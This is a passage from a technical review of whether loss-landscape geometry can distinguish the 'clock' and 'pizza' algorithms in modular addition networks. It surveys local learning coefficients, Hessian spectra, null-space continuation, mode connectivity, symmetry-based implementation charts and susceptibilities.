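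This comparison is fairer than the one with random tables because it keeps the task, training pairs and sampler settings the same. It supports the claim that these networks become more degenerate as they generalise. But the estimates only approximate the LLC. Cullen and colleagues set nβ to 30 and the localisation strength γ to 5, so a direction with a curvature of 1/6 adds only ¼ to the estimate instead of ½, and flatter directions add even less. Part of the fall could come from directions that became flatter without becoming completely flat. A Hessian-based measure of total curvature did fall along with the LLC during grokking, but it rose again afterwards while the LLC kept falling, so a general flattening can't explain the whole decline.

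Larger learning rates gave lower LLC peaks and a shorter delay before generalisation. Cullen and colleagues measured the delay by averaging the gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run, counting only runs that ended with at least 95% validation accuracy. They interpret the effect of learning rate as a sign that large learning rates steer training away from sharper regions with higher LLCs, but they don't derive this explanation from the theory.

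Panickssery and Vaintrob tried something similar in 2023, with p = 53 and a checkpoint every 60 batches. Because the weights aren't at a minimum partway through training, they restricted each sampling run to directions at right angles to the gradient at its starting point, to keep the sampler from moving towards lower loss. They report that the estimates closely tracked the loss on unseen pairs and reflected the transition from memorising to generalising. The early rise in the estimate is harder to interpret because the training loss was falling at the same time, which could explain the rise without any change of mechanism.

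*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports the largest published set of LLC estimates from before and after grokking. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks with Panickssery and Vaintrob's architecture and p = 53 on 40% of the pairs. Only 168 grokked. For these, he estimated the LLC before and after the transition and tested whether the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in its free energy.

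The data showed a trend, but the fitted line explained little of the variation between runs. The trend's direction is also hard to interpret. Lakkapragada defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one, which is positive when free energy falls, but he also states that the change is negative and describes grokking as a decrease. For telling mechanisms apart, the useful part of the study is its sample of 168 networks. Measuring their gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance would show whether either score correlates with the LLC among networks that share an architecture and a task, but the paper doesn't report these scores.

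Lakkapragada also mentions finding the opposite order on a different task, fitting a sine-wave function. A wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower LLC than a linear model that used sines and cosines and generalised, which he attributes to the wide network's many redundancies. A low LLC therefore does not always indicate a generalising mechanism.

### The effect of network size

Panickssery and Vaintrob's largest network had more than three times as many weights as their smallest, but its LLC estimates were only slightly higher. This fits the theory, in which redundant weights add nothing to the LLC. Cullen and colleagues, by contrast, found that the estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width eventually generalised.

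The two studies may disagree because they used different activation functions, losses and sampler settings. Cullen and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, that each added unit gives a network in general position more independent directions, so the LLC keeps rising with width. Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks may instead have used their extra units redundantly.

The sampling could also contribute. Cullen and colleagues ran each chain for 700 steps with a step size of 10⁻⁴. With their other settings, the variance of the weights in a direction with a curvature of 0.1 would reach only about 43% of its final value by then. An estimate made before the weights have finished spreading depends on how steep each direction is as well as on the number of directions, so it could grow with width even if the true LLC didn't. Longer runs at several widths would test this.

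This disagreement matters for comparing clocks and pizzas because, in Zhong and colleagues' networks, the attention rate at which clocks replace pizzas rises with width. A sample with mixed widths could therefore have more pizzas among its wider networks. If Cullen and colleagues are right about size, the pizzas in such a sample could have higher LLCs simply because they are wider.

### What these studies leave open about clocks and pizzas

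Panickssery and Vaintrob came closest to a direct comparison. They planned a further post on how to distinguish pizza circuits from clock circuits exactly, but it doesn't seem to have appeared, and Vaintrob's later post doesn't discuss the two algorithms. There also seems to be no published LLC estimate for Models A and B, the pizza and clock examples whose trained weights Zhong and colleagues released.

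The networks in all three LLC studies are also a poor sample for this purpose because they probably include few pizzas. In each study, a and b have separate weights into the hidden layer, which is equivalent to concatenating the inputs. Networks that concatenate their inputs tend to have clock-like logits and to form tori instead of discs. Without labels, though, nobody can be sure how few of the networks are pizzas.

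Cullen and colleagues' use of squared error makes pizzas even less likely. Squared error has the same target for the correct answer on every pair, so as the loss approaches zero, the correct output can no longer depend on a − b, which is the defining sign of a pizza. Squared error also heavily penalises the false peaks at 2a and 2b that He and colleagues found in squaring networks. Cross-entropy is less restrictive, because it can become very small as long as the correct logit is far enough above the others.

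The late-stage formula can't replace the missing measurements. It contains only K and p, so any two solutions in general position with the same width have the same LLC, whatever algorithms they use. Trained networks with circular features probably aren't in general position, because the incoming weights of all units at one frequency are combinations of the same few waves. There are four waves when a and b have separate phases, but only two combinations of them when the phases are equal, as in a pizza network. That could give the two algorithms different LLCs, but the formula omits the overlaps between units that would cause the difference.

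The 10% spread that Panickssery and Vaintrob found was among networks with the same architecture and task but different random initializations and numbers of circuits. It roughly indicates how precise a comparison of clocks and pizzas would need to be. If their learning coefficients differed by less than 10%, a single estimate would be weak evidence of which kind a network was, though averages over many networks might still show the difference.

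The LLCs of Models A and B would be easy to estimate but hard to interpret. Model A's attention is constant, so the weights that would otherwise compute it have no effect on the outputs and add nothing to the LLC. In Model B, those weights do affect the outputs, so Model B could have the higher LLC even if the two networks processed their circles in the same way.

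## Hessian spectra and flat directions

The LLC is a single number, but the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has d eigenvalues for a network with d weights. These eigenvalues could therefore in principle distinguish networks that have the same LLC.

### What the eigenvalues, rank and trace measure

At a minimum of the loss, changing the weights by a small vector δ raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian. Moving a small distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ½ht², so directions with large eigenvalues are steep and those with zero eigenvalues are flat. The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues and measures total curvature. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the loss by about ½σ² times the trace on average.

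The Hessian's rank limits the LLC but doesn't determine it. For example, the loss w⁴ has second derivative 12w², which is zero at w = 0, so its rank there is 0, the same as for a constant loss. But the LLC is ¼ for w⁴ and 0 for the constant loss. At a minimum where the Hessian has rank r, the curved directions contribute r/2 to the LLC, and the other d − r directions together contribute between 0 and (d − r)/4, because the loss along them rises no faster than a fourth power.

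In trained networks, the rank also depends on how small an eigenvalue has to be to count as zero. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, computed every Hessian eigenvalue for recurrent networks with 4,611 weights each. About 2,900 directions counted as curved when the cutoff was one ten-millionth of the largest eigenvalue, but only 46 did when it was one hundredth. The eigenvalues declined smoothly, with no gap to suggest a natural cutoff.

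The trace needs no cutoff and can be estimated without writing out the Hessian. The main network of Cullen and colleagues has 162,816 weights, so its Hessian H has about 26.5 billion entries. They use Hutchinson's method, which draws random vectors v for which vvᵀ averages to the identity matrix, computes vᵀHv for each, and averages the results. If each entry of v is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the off-diagonal entries of H cancel on average and the diagonal ones add up to the trace. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), v = (1, 1) gives 7 and v = (1, −1) gives 3. Their average is 5, the trace. Automatic differentiation computes Hv in roughly the time it takes to compute one gradient.

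### The same function with different curvature

A two-layer network with one weight per layer, u and v, has output uvx and loss ½(uv − 1)², so it is correct whenever uv = 1. There, the Hessian has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²), and its eigenvalues are 0 and u² + v². Its trace is 2 at u = v = 1 but 100.01 at u = 10, v = 0.1, even though the network multiplies x by u and v in both cases and computes the same function. The Hessian's rank is 1 and the LLC is ½ at both points.

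The same trick works in larger networks. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that changes to a network's weights that preserve its outputs can give the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian arbitrary values, as *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) recounts. Weight decay reduces the problem somewhat, because it favours a particular balance between the layers (in this example, u = v). Traces are therefore easier to compare between networks trained to convergence with the same weight decay.

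Confidence also affects curvature. If a network gives an answer probability q, the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that answer's logit is q(1 − q), which shrinks as q approaches 1. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) uses this kind of argument to predict that low-loss solutions with large weights look flat. In experiments on image classifiers, networks trained with a penalty on large weights were sharper but generalised better.

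This could make the curvature differ between clocks and pizzas solely because their outputs differ. In the earlier example with p = 7, the clock assigned a probability of 96% to the correct answer for 1 + 4, and the pizza assigned it 49%. The second derivative, which does not yet account for the network's internal computation, is then 0.04 for the clock and 0.25 for the pizza.

### Curvature in modular addition networks

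In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob extend their argument about multiple circuits to a dimension based on Hessian eigenvalues. This dimension should be zero if any one circuit is enough for a low loss, and grow in proportion to the number of circuits if the network needs them all. Their LLC estimates matched neither prediction, but they don't report a Hessian measurement for comparison. If the network does need all its circuits, a clock network with seven circles could have a higher Hessian rank than one with four, so a comparison with pizzas would have to control for the number of circles.

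Cullen and colleagues measured the Hessian trace. Like the LLC, it peaked before their networks generalised and fell during generalisation, but it then rose again while the LLC kept falling.

This is possible because the trace depends on how steep the curved directions are, while the LLC mostly depends on how many there are. If a network goes from ten directions with curvature 1 to five with curvature 10, its trace rises from 10 to 50, but the expected LLC estimate falls from 4.3 to 2.5 with the sampler settings that Cullen and colleagues used. They suggest that late in training, weight decay similarly simplifies the network's internal representation while sharpening the directions that still matter. A change of scale between the layers could also raise the trace. Either way, the trace can change considerably after a network reaches its final accuracy, so two networks with the same mechanism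 could have different traces because one trained for longer.

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested whether flatness makes a network generalise, using transformers with one or two layers and p = 97 or 113. Harwani trained them with sharpness-aware minimisation, which moves to nearby weights where the loss is higher, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This favours flat regions. Without weight decay, the method produced much flatter networks that still only memorised. Combined with weight decay, it made networks generalise up to four times sooner than with weight decay alone.

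Harwani also proves that a memorising and a generalising network can have exactly the same trace. In the example, each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The memorising network has one ReLU unit for each training example. The generalising network has one for each combination of values of the first C entries, where C is at least 2. In both networks, every training example activates exactly one unit, with the same strength r.

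For squared error at a perfect fit, the Hessian is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on example i. Its trace is therefore the average squared length of these gradients. For both networks this is r² + (d + 1)/r², which equals 12 when d = 10 and r = 1.

The ranks differ, though. With 500 training examples, the memorising network's Hessian has rank 500, because each example's gradient involves a different unit. For C = 2, the generalising network has four units, and the gradients at each unit span at most nine dimensions, so the rank is at most 36. The full spectrum can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that the trace can't, at least when one stores answers separately and the other shares its units between examples. Clocks and pizzas both share their units between many pairs, so there's no reason to expect such a large gap between them.

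### Changing the internals along flat directions

If a network can move along flat directions and end up with a different mechanism, then being in a particular low-loss region doesn't determine the mechanism. Huang and colleagues tested this with a method they call Hessian null-space continuation. They start with a trained network and define a new loss, half the average squared difference between its original outputs and its current ones. This function-matching loss is exactly zero at the start. The method then has four steps:

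1. Find the directions whose Hessian eigenvalues are below a cutoff.
2. Move the weights a short way along those directions.
3. Take a few gradient steps on the function-matching loss to undo any drift in the outputs.
4. Recompute the flat directions when the drift exceeds a limit, and otherwise continue from the new weights.

The walk can be random, or steered to make the hidden activity as different as possible from the original.

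Their recurrent networks had to store the last nonzero input on each of three channels, which gives eight possible memory states. The trained networks stored each state as a fixed point, a pattern of activity that stays the same when there is no input. After a random walk, the fixed points had disappeared, and the activity kept moving within eight separate regions while the outputs stayed stable. Every network they compared had an accuracy above 99.9%. The random walk changed how the networks store memories, which is more than a rearrangement of their units.

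In an image classifier with 22 million weights, a steered walk changed the weights by only 1.3% in norm and lowered top-1 accuracy on ImageNet by less than 1%. Yet the network's internal representations ended up resembling the original ones less than an untrained network's did.

The outputs matched only approximately, and only on the inputs tested. One of the steered recurrent networks was less robust to disturbances in its hidden activity, and another lost its memories over long delays. On modular addition, a researcher could match the outputs on all p² pairs, leaving no inputs untested. Huang and colleagues didn't apply their method to modular addition.

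These results are good evidence that one connected low-loss region can contain several mechanisms. A researcher therefore can't identify a network's mechanism from the region it's in, or assume that moving along flat directions preserves the mechanism. The Hessian can still differ between the two ends of a walk. The flat directions change along the way, which is why the method has to recompute them, and the eigenvalues might change with the mechanism. But the rescaling example shows that the eigenvalues can also change while the mechanism stays the same. To identify a mechanism from the curvature at one point, a researcher would first need to know which features of the spectrum correspond to which mechanism.

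Flat directions are also harder to follow on the ordinary task loss. Training usually stops while the loss still has a slight slope, so moving in a direction with no curvature can still raise the loss. Huang and colleagues took 300 steps from each of four recurrent networks along the flat direction in which the task loss rose fastest, and the loss increased roughly tenfold. When they used the function-matching loss instead, the task loss stayed within 10% of its starting value. Modular addition networks trained with weight decay would have the same problem, because their training also stops where the task loss still has a slope.

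### Features that change while the training loss stays level

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found large internal changes in models trained on modular addition. "Flat" in their title means that the training loss stays nearly level over time, not that the loss surface has low curvature.

They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units on addition modulo 31, using 768 of the 961 pairs. Apart from weight decay, each update had a fixed size however small the gradient was, so the weights could keep moving when the loss was level. Before starting these runs, they chose the period from update 4,500 to update 12,000. During that period, every network answered every training pair correctly, and the training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8%. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

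To track the hidden features, they measured the share of the variation in hidden activity that depends only on a + b, which rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. At intervals, they also fitted a new output layer to the training pairs without installing it in the network. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs by update 6,500, while the networks themselves took until at least update 9,631. The hidden features could therefore support correct answers well before the network's own output layer gave them.

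The loss stayed level because it depends on the model's confidence as well as its correctness, and weight decay limited that confidence. In a one-block transformer with p = 113, the training loss even rose by a median of 33% as accuracy on unseen pairs improved.

So a level training loss is poor evidence that the mechanism has stopped changing. But these networks' answers to unseen pairs changed, so they didn't move between two ways of computing the same function. Although the networks were trained on modular addition, the result is less direct evidence about clocks and pizzas than the walks of Huang and colleagues.

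### Low-loss paths between networks

Mode connectivity offers another geometric test. Two trained networks are mode-connected if a path through weight space joins them without the loss rising much along it. If such paths joined networks with the same mechanism but not networks with different ones, we could use them to group networks by mechanism.

The simplest path is a straight line, which averages the two sets of weights in changing proportions. It can fail even when both networks use the same mechanism. For example, the network ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) computes |x| with weights (1, −1) or (−1, 1), which differ only in the order of the two units. Halfway between them, both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every x. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that straight lines between raw weights typically fail, but often work after researchers account for symmetries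 such as the order of the units.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, count two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their predictions unaffected. They report that networks with no straight low-loss path between them use dissimilar mechanisms. The example of swapped units above shows that this can only hold after accounting for symmetries. Huang and colleagues cite the same work as showing that curved low-loss paths can connect dissimilar networks, so a curved path wouldn't be evidence of a shared mechanism.

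This definition is ambiguous for modular addition. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves an ideal clock's logits and answer unchanged, but it changes a pizza's logits, though usually not its answer. Whether the two algorithms count as similar depends on whether "prediction" means the answer or the probabilities.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* joins transformers trained on addition modulo 97 with curved low-loss paths, found using the method of *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025). Along the paths, loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%, which allows at most 14 wrong answers out of 9,409. Ten repeats gave similar results. The experiment didn't classify the networks at the ends of the paths as clocks or pizzas. If the whole low-loss region is connected, as the paper conjectures, then curved paths join every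 pair of good solutions, including any clock and pizza in that architecture, so the test can't distinguish them.

In a related argument, the forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* claims that a network's path through a three-dimensional picture of the loss doesn't correspond to a switch between memorising and generalising algorithms, because circuits for both coexist during training.

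### Testing clocks and pizzas

No published study appears to have measured Hessian spectra or mode connectivity in networks labelled as clocks and pizzas. Zhong and colleagues provide the trained weights of Models A and B, so the measurements would be feasible.

The trace of the Hessian would be a poor way to tell clocks from pizzas. For squared error at a perfect fit, it adds up the squared lengths of the logits' gradients. Unless a = b, this sum doesn't depend on the angle between the gradients for the two input embeddings, which is what gradient symmetricity measures. Two networks could have the same trace and very different gradient symmetricity. The individual eigenvalues contain more information, but they combine the effects of all the weights and all the input pairs, and nobody has worked out what pattern a clock or a pizza should produce.

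A path between Models A and B requires a single architecture that can represent both. Model B's architecture can represent Model A, because setting the weights that compute attention scores to zero makes the attention constant, and other weights can be rescaled to compensate. A straight path would also require matching the hidden units, and it might still fail because the two networks use different frequencies. A clock and a pizza network that both have learned attention and use the same frequencies would be a better pair.

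Null-space continuation might be more informative, because a researcher could use it to look for a change of mechanism while holding the outputs fixed. It couldn't turn an ideal clock into an ideal pizza, since their logits differ. But the main network of Yip and colleagues doubles angles as a pizza does and still has clock-like logits, so angle doubling doesn't require pizza-like logits. Starting from a clock with learned attention, the researcher could steer towards higher gradient symmetricity while keeping the logits on every input pair the same. If this succeeded, comparing the Hessian spectra along the path would show whether curvature changes with the mechanism when the outputs don't.

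## Geometry measured relative to a specified mechanism

The Hessian of a whole network reflects every change to its weights, including changes that would break the clock or pizza algorithm. A researcher can instead choose a family of changes in advance and measure the loss only along those. Lžičař chooses the family to match an assumed mechanism and uses modular addition as the main example.

### Implementation charts

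Lžičař first fixes the predictions, meaning the probability of every answer for every input. An implementation chart is a family of small logit changes that an assumed mechanism permits, with coordinates u that are zero at the fixed predictions. A lookup table has separate coordinates for every pair (a, b), while a shared rule uses a single list of p scores, indexed by c − a − b, for all pairs.

The active dimension of a chart is the number of independent ways in which small changes to its coordinates can alter the predictions. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to u. Adding the same constant to all the logits for one pair leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so Lžičař ignores such changes. The rank of what remains is the active dimension. It equals the rank of the Hessian in the chart's coordinates,

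H = AᵀFA,

where F weights each change in the logits by its effect on the loss. The loss here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the fixed predictions, which is zero when the probabilities match and positive otherwise. Every answer needs a probability above zero, or F would hide some changes.

The active dimension doesn't change if you rescale the coordinates, add unused ones, or split one into two that sum to it. It therefore avoids a problem with curvature, which changes when you rescale a network's layers.

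A network's predictions alone don't determine its active dimension, which also depends on the changes the chart allows. For any r independent directions in the space of logits, adding multiples of those directions to the fixed logits gives a chart with the same predictions at u = 0 and an active dimension of r.

### Counting orbits

Lžičař's main theorem gives the active dimension when a mechanism has exact symmetries. A symmetry here is a relabelling of inputs and answers that leaves the predictions unchanged, and an orbit is a set of items that the symmetries turn into one another. If the chart allows only changes that respect the symmetries, then

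active dimension = (orbits of input–answer combinations) − (orbits of inputs).

All the combinations in one orbit must have the same logit change, so each orbit has one free number. The subtraction removes constants that don't affect the softmax output.

A lookup table has no symmetry constraints, so its active dimension is the number of combinations (a, b, c) minus the number of pairs (a, b), which is p³ − p² = p²(p − 1). The shared rule is unchanged when a shifts by s, b by t and c by s + t. These shifts can turn any pair into any other, so the pairs form one orbit. They never change c − a − b, so the combinations form p orbits, and the shared rule's active dimension is p − 1.

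Both charts can start from identical predictions, for example with a logit of 3 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. At p = 5, the lookup chart has rank 100 and the shared chart rank 4. Each chart's LLC is half its rank, so the values are 50 and 2. These values aren't forecasts for trained networks. The lookup value grows as p³, whereas Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates for networks that memorised random tables grew as p².

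### Tests on trained and compiled networks

Lžičař trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units to match these softened predictions on every pair. With all their weights free to change, the networks had ranks of 100, 294 and 1,210 for p = 5, 7 and 11, matching the lookup formula exactly. Keeping only the part of each network's response that follows the shared rule lowered the ranks to 4, 6 and 10. The rank of the same trained weights therefore depends on the chart.

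Randomly initialised networks at p = 5 and 7 gave the same ranks as trained ones, both with all the weights free and with the shared rule imposed. The ranks therefore don't show that training produced any modular structure. They probably match because these networks have many more weights than there are independent ways to change the predictions. At p = 11 there are 6,347 weights for 1,210 independent changes, so almost any setting of the weights allows all of them. At p = 59, the same architecture would have 15,611 weights, far fewer than the lookup rank of 201,898, so the number of weights would limit the rank.

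A second experiment tests whether charts can distinguish between proposed mechanisms. Lžičař used Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, to build two transformers that detect an *a* followed immediately by a *b*. One program uses a single joint rule, and the other combines two separate checks. They agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters.

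The compiler identifies the two directions in the network's internal activity that carry the relevant information at each of four intermediate computations. Lžičař removed those two directions and recorded how the logits changed. Each candidate chart could vary the strength of two directions. Lžičař fitted each chart to the recorded change on three quarters of the sequences and tested it on the rest. A perfect fit would give an error of 0, and predicting no change would give an error of 1. The compiler's directions had an error of essentially 0, and every incorrect pair of named directions had an error of at least 0.67. The best of 500 random pairs had an error between 0.009 and 0.058, depending on the computation.

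The compiler's chart had an advantage because the test removed exactly the directions the chart describes. The failure of the named alternatives is more informative, but it depended on the set-up. At the networks' final outputs, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. When Lžičař let each chart mix its two directions freely, at least 99.8% of random candidates tied with the correct one in three of the four intermediate tests.

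Trained networks also rarely have exact symmetries, and even a tiny asymmetry can raise the exact rank a lot. Lžičař suggests looking for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues instead. In a network with p = 7 that shared its rule almost exactly, the sixth eigenvalue was 0.15 and the seventh was 0.000014. A drop after p − 1 eigenvalues would be consistent with a shared rule, but another mechanism with the same number of strong directions could also produce it.

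### Ranks for clocks and pizzas

Lžičař doesn't discuss the clock and pizza algorithms, so the calculation in this subsection is this report's own. It applies the orbit-count theorem to the two algorithms' ideal logit formulas.

The clock's logits are built from terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), which depend only on c − a − b. They stay the same under every shift the shared rule allows, so the clock's rank is p − 1.

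The pizza's terms have the extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which generally changes if a and b shift by different amounts. The logits stay the same only when a and b both shift by s and c shifts by 2s. The pairs (a, b) then form p orbits, one for each value of a − b, and the combinations (a, b, c) form p² orbits, one for each choice of a − b and c − a − b. For odd p, the pizza's rank is therefore p² − p = p(p − 1). The pizza's chart allows a separate list of scores for each value of a − b, while the clock's chart has one list for all of them.

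Swapping a and b also leaves the pizza's logits unchanged. If the chart must also preserve this symmetry, the differences d and −d must share a list. That leaves (p + 1)/2 lists, each with p − 1 independent changes, so the rank is (p² − 1)/2. The clock's rank stays at p − 1 because swapping a and b doesn't change c − a − b.

| Symmetries that the chart respects | Rank | Rank at p = 59 | Rank at p = 59 with negation |
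|---|---|---|---|
| None (lookup) | p²(p − 1) | 201,898 | 100,949 |
| a and b shift together (pizza) | p(p − 1) | 3,422 | 1,711 |
| a and b shift together or swap (pizza) | (p² − 1)/2 | 1,740 | 870 |
| All shifts of a and b (clock) | p − 1 | 58 | 29 |

The last column adds another symmetry of both formulas. Replacing a, b and c with −a, −b and −c leaves every cosine unchanged, and requiring the chart to preserve this symmetry halves each rank. So after choosing an algorithm, a researcher still has to decide which of its symmetries count as part of the mechanism.

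These ranks measure the assumed symmetry rather than a trained network, since the calculation uses no weights. The pizza's rank is higher than the clock's because the pizza formula has fewer symmetries. A small change to real weights would usually break the symmetries of both charts. For example, changing the embedding of the number 3 directly affects only the 117 of 3,481 pairs that contain a 3.

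Another reasonable choice of chart removes the difference. This chart allows changes only to the strength of each frequency's contribution to the logits. At p = 59, each of the 29 distinct frequencies adds one independent change in either formula, so the clock and the pizza both have rank 29. The gap between 58 and 3,422 therefore comes from the symmetry charts rather than from the algorithms themselves.

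A researcher could still use the symmetry charts to test trained networks. They could slightly enlarge one circle in the embeddings, a change that treats all the numbers alike, and see whether the change in the logits depends only on c − a − b or also on a − b. The pizza's chart contains every change in the clock's chart and 3,364 more, so it will always fit at least as well. The researcher would therefore need to test whether those extra changes improve predictions on pairs left out of the fit.

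Measuring the response to enlarging only the main circle could reveal more than the logits do. In the main network of Yip and colleagues, this change should upset the circle's balance with the waves at double the frequency, so the response could look like a pizza's even though the original logits look like a clock's.

### LLCs restricted to chosen weights or data

Computing a restricted LLC requires a choice of weights or data, but not a formula for the mechanism. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines two such restrictions. The weight-refined LLC varies only one component's weights and holds the rest at their trained values. The data-refined LLC computes the loss on a different dataset, such as computer code instead of general text. Both are otherwise estimated in the same way as the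 ordinary LLC.

Wang and colleagues applied both to a small language model with two layers of attention heads. They tracked each head's weight-refined LLC through training and grouped the curves by shape. The groups matched the types they had separately assigned to the heads based on what each head does. Two heads that continue repeated sequences ended training with nearly the same weight-refined LLC, but measuring the loss on code distinguished them. Removing each head in turn confirmed that one was more involved in predicting punctuation and other syntax.

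This is better evidence of a link between geometry and function than a single LLC for the whole network would be. But Wang and colleagues rely on the whole curve during training, not only its final value. They also claim only that their estimates probably rank the heads correctly, not that the estimates are accurate.

Models A and B would be easier to compare if loss geometry were measured over only some of their weights. Only Model B uses attention, so a researcher could hold fixed the weights that compute it and measure only the embeddings or the perceptron.

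Restricting the data as well would allow a more specific prediction. In a pizza network, the hidden units for one frequency receive almost no input from pairs that are nearly opposite on that frequency's circle, so changing those units' weights should have little effect on the loss for those pairs. At p = 59, the shortest midpoint vector has length 0.027. Curvature scales with the square of the length, so it would be about 0.07% of the curvature for a midpoint at the edge of the circle. In an ideal clock, the weights would matter about equally for all pairs.

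The exact LLC might not reflect this, but the sampling estimate would fall, since very shallow directions contribute little to it. A pizza's lower confidence on these pairs would weaken the effect by making the loss more sensitive to changes in the logits. The hidden units' biases would also weaken it because they don't shrink with the midpoint.

Experiments on a larger model suggest that restricted geometry mainly measures how much a component matters. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how the language model Pythia-1B matches brackets. They first used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 attention heads and perceptron layers, without looking at the geometry. Then they measured the curvature of all 144 such components in the model at 154 points in training and compared it with the effect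 of removing each component.

The median correlation between changes in a component's total curvature and changes in the effect of removing it was 0.51. It was almost the same, 0.50, when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own removal effect with the median over all components, so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. The correlation was also only slightly higher inside the circuit (0.56) than outside it (0.49). Ji and colleagues conclude that geometry alone can't show which computation a change reflects.

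Their method offers two improvements for modular addition. It measures the KL divergence from the network's own predictions, so the trained weights are an exact minimum even if the ordinary loss still has a slope there. It also rejects weight perturbations that change the predictions too much. In Pythia-1B, the standard sampler moved weights by several times their typical size, too far to describe the geometry around the original solution.

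### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how a component's local geometry responds to a small change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, start with φ, the rise in the loss when only the component's weights move. Its average over samples near the trained weights, ⟨φ⟩, is closely related to the weight-refined LLC. If h is the extra share of the data that goes to one example, the susceptibility is

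χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0,

which equals −Cov(φ, ℓ − L), where ℓ is the loss on that example and L is the average loss. This second form needs no retraining or new data mix. The sampler disturbs the weights, records the losses, and the covariance shows which examples suffer along with the component.

Repeating this for many examples and components gives a matrix. Snikkers and colleagues used such a matrix to recover the internal states of finite automata. Baker and colleagues used one to separate types of attention head in a small language model. In one layer of that model, a single pattern shared by the heads explained 99% of the variation, so the differences between heads were a small part of the signal.

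On modular addition with p = 59, the matrix could have a row for each of the 3,481 pairs and a column for the hidden units at each frequency. After subtracting the part common to all pairs, each column should depend on a − b and fade for nearly opposite pairs in a pizza network, but not in an ideal clock. Model B could have pizza-like columns despite its clock label, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that its hidden units also respond more weakly as a and b get further apart.

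Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used susceptibilities to influence which algorithm a network learns. They trained transformers to classify sequences of brackets, using data that two algorithms fitted perfectly. One checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other only checks that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affects the LLC of each solution, then reweighted the examples where the effects differed most. Retraining on the reweighted data changed the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm.

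This links the LLC to the choice of algorithm by experiment, not only by correlation, although changing the mix of examples could also affect training in other ways. The two bracket algorithms are easier to tell apart than a clock and a pizza. They give different answers for a closing bracket followed by an opening one, so testing a network on new inputs can show which one it uses. In a similar experiment on modular addition, researchers would look for input pairs that affect the LLCs of clocks and pizzas differently, then check whether giving those pairs more weight changes how often each algorithm appears.

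### Programs as singularities

Murfet and Troiani can interpret the geometry of a Turing machine in detail because they specify what a small change to its code means. A universal machine runs the Turing machine by reading its code, and each coordinate is the probability of one particular error when it reads an entry. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways a single error of type i can make the output wrong on input x. Murfet and Troiani calculate the Hessian of a polynomial that has the same flat directions as the loss. Up to a constant, its entry for errors i and j is the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs. If two parts of a program handle separate groups of inputs, no input is sensitive to errors in both, so the Hessian entries linking the two parts are zero.

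One worked example is a machine that accepts any string containing an A. Its code allows 30 kinds of error. When the machine runs for two steps on six short strings, the loss curves in only four of the 30 directions. Twenty-four of the errors never change an output on their own. The other six give two more flat directions, because three of them affect only the string BA, so a change in one can offset a change in another. The Hessian therefore shows which parts of the code matter and which have overlapping effects.

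A restriction can also hide differences. Murfet and Troiani compare this machine with another that does the same job using different instructions. When they allow only one kind of error, in the instruction for reading the first A, both machines have the same curvature and a restricted LLC of ½. Similarly, a clock and a pizza could have equal LLCs in their output weights and still differ elsewhere.

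For modular addition, this work suggests how to interpret individual entries of the Hessian. A researcher could calculate how each weight affects each of the p² pairs and look for groups of weights that affect the same pairs. But changing a weight in a network has no agreed meaning like "misread this instruction". Murfet and Troiani say that if a program's code is made continuous in an arbitrary way, the geometry will generally have no deeper relation to the program's internal structure. Nobody designed a transformer's weights so that small changes would correspond to meaningful errors in the clock or pizza algorithm.

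### Does the restriction presuppose the mechanism?

If a researcher has to specify the mechanism before measuring the geometry, the measurement can't discover that mechanism. The ranks of 58 and 3,422 therefore can't be used to label a network, because they come from the symmetries the researcher assumed. Lžičař accepts this point and says a chart needs separate support from the architecture, a compiler or interventions.

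Murfet and Troiani's geometry also depends on the choice of universal machine. They don't expect a Turing machine to have one natural geometry, because different universal machines execute the same code differently. For example, a universal machine could recognise part of a program and look up its result instead of running it, and the geometry would then not reflect the structure of that part.

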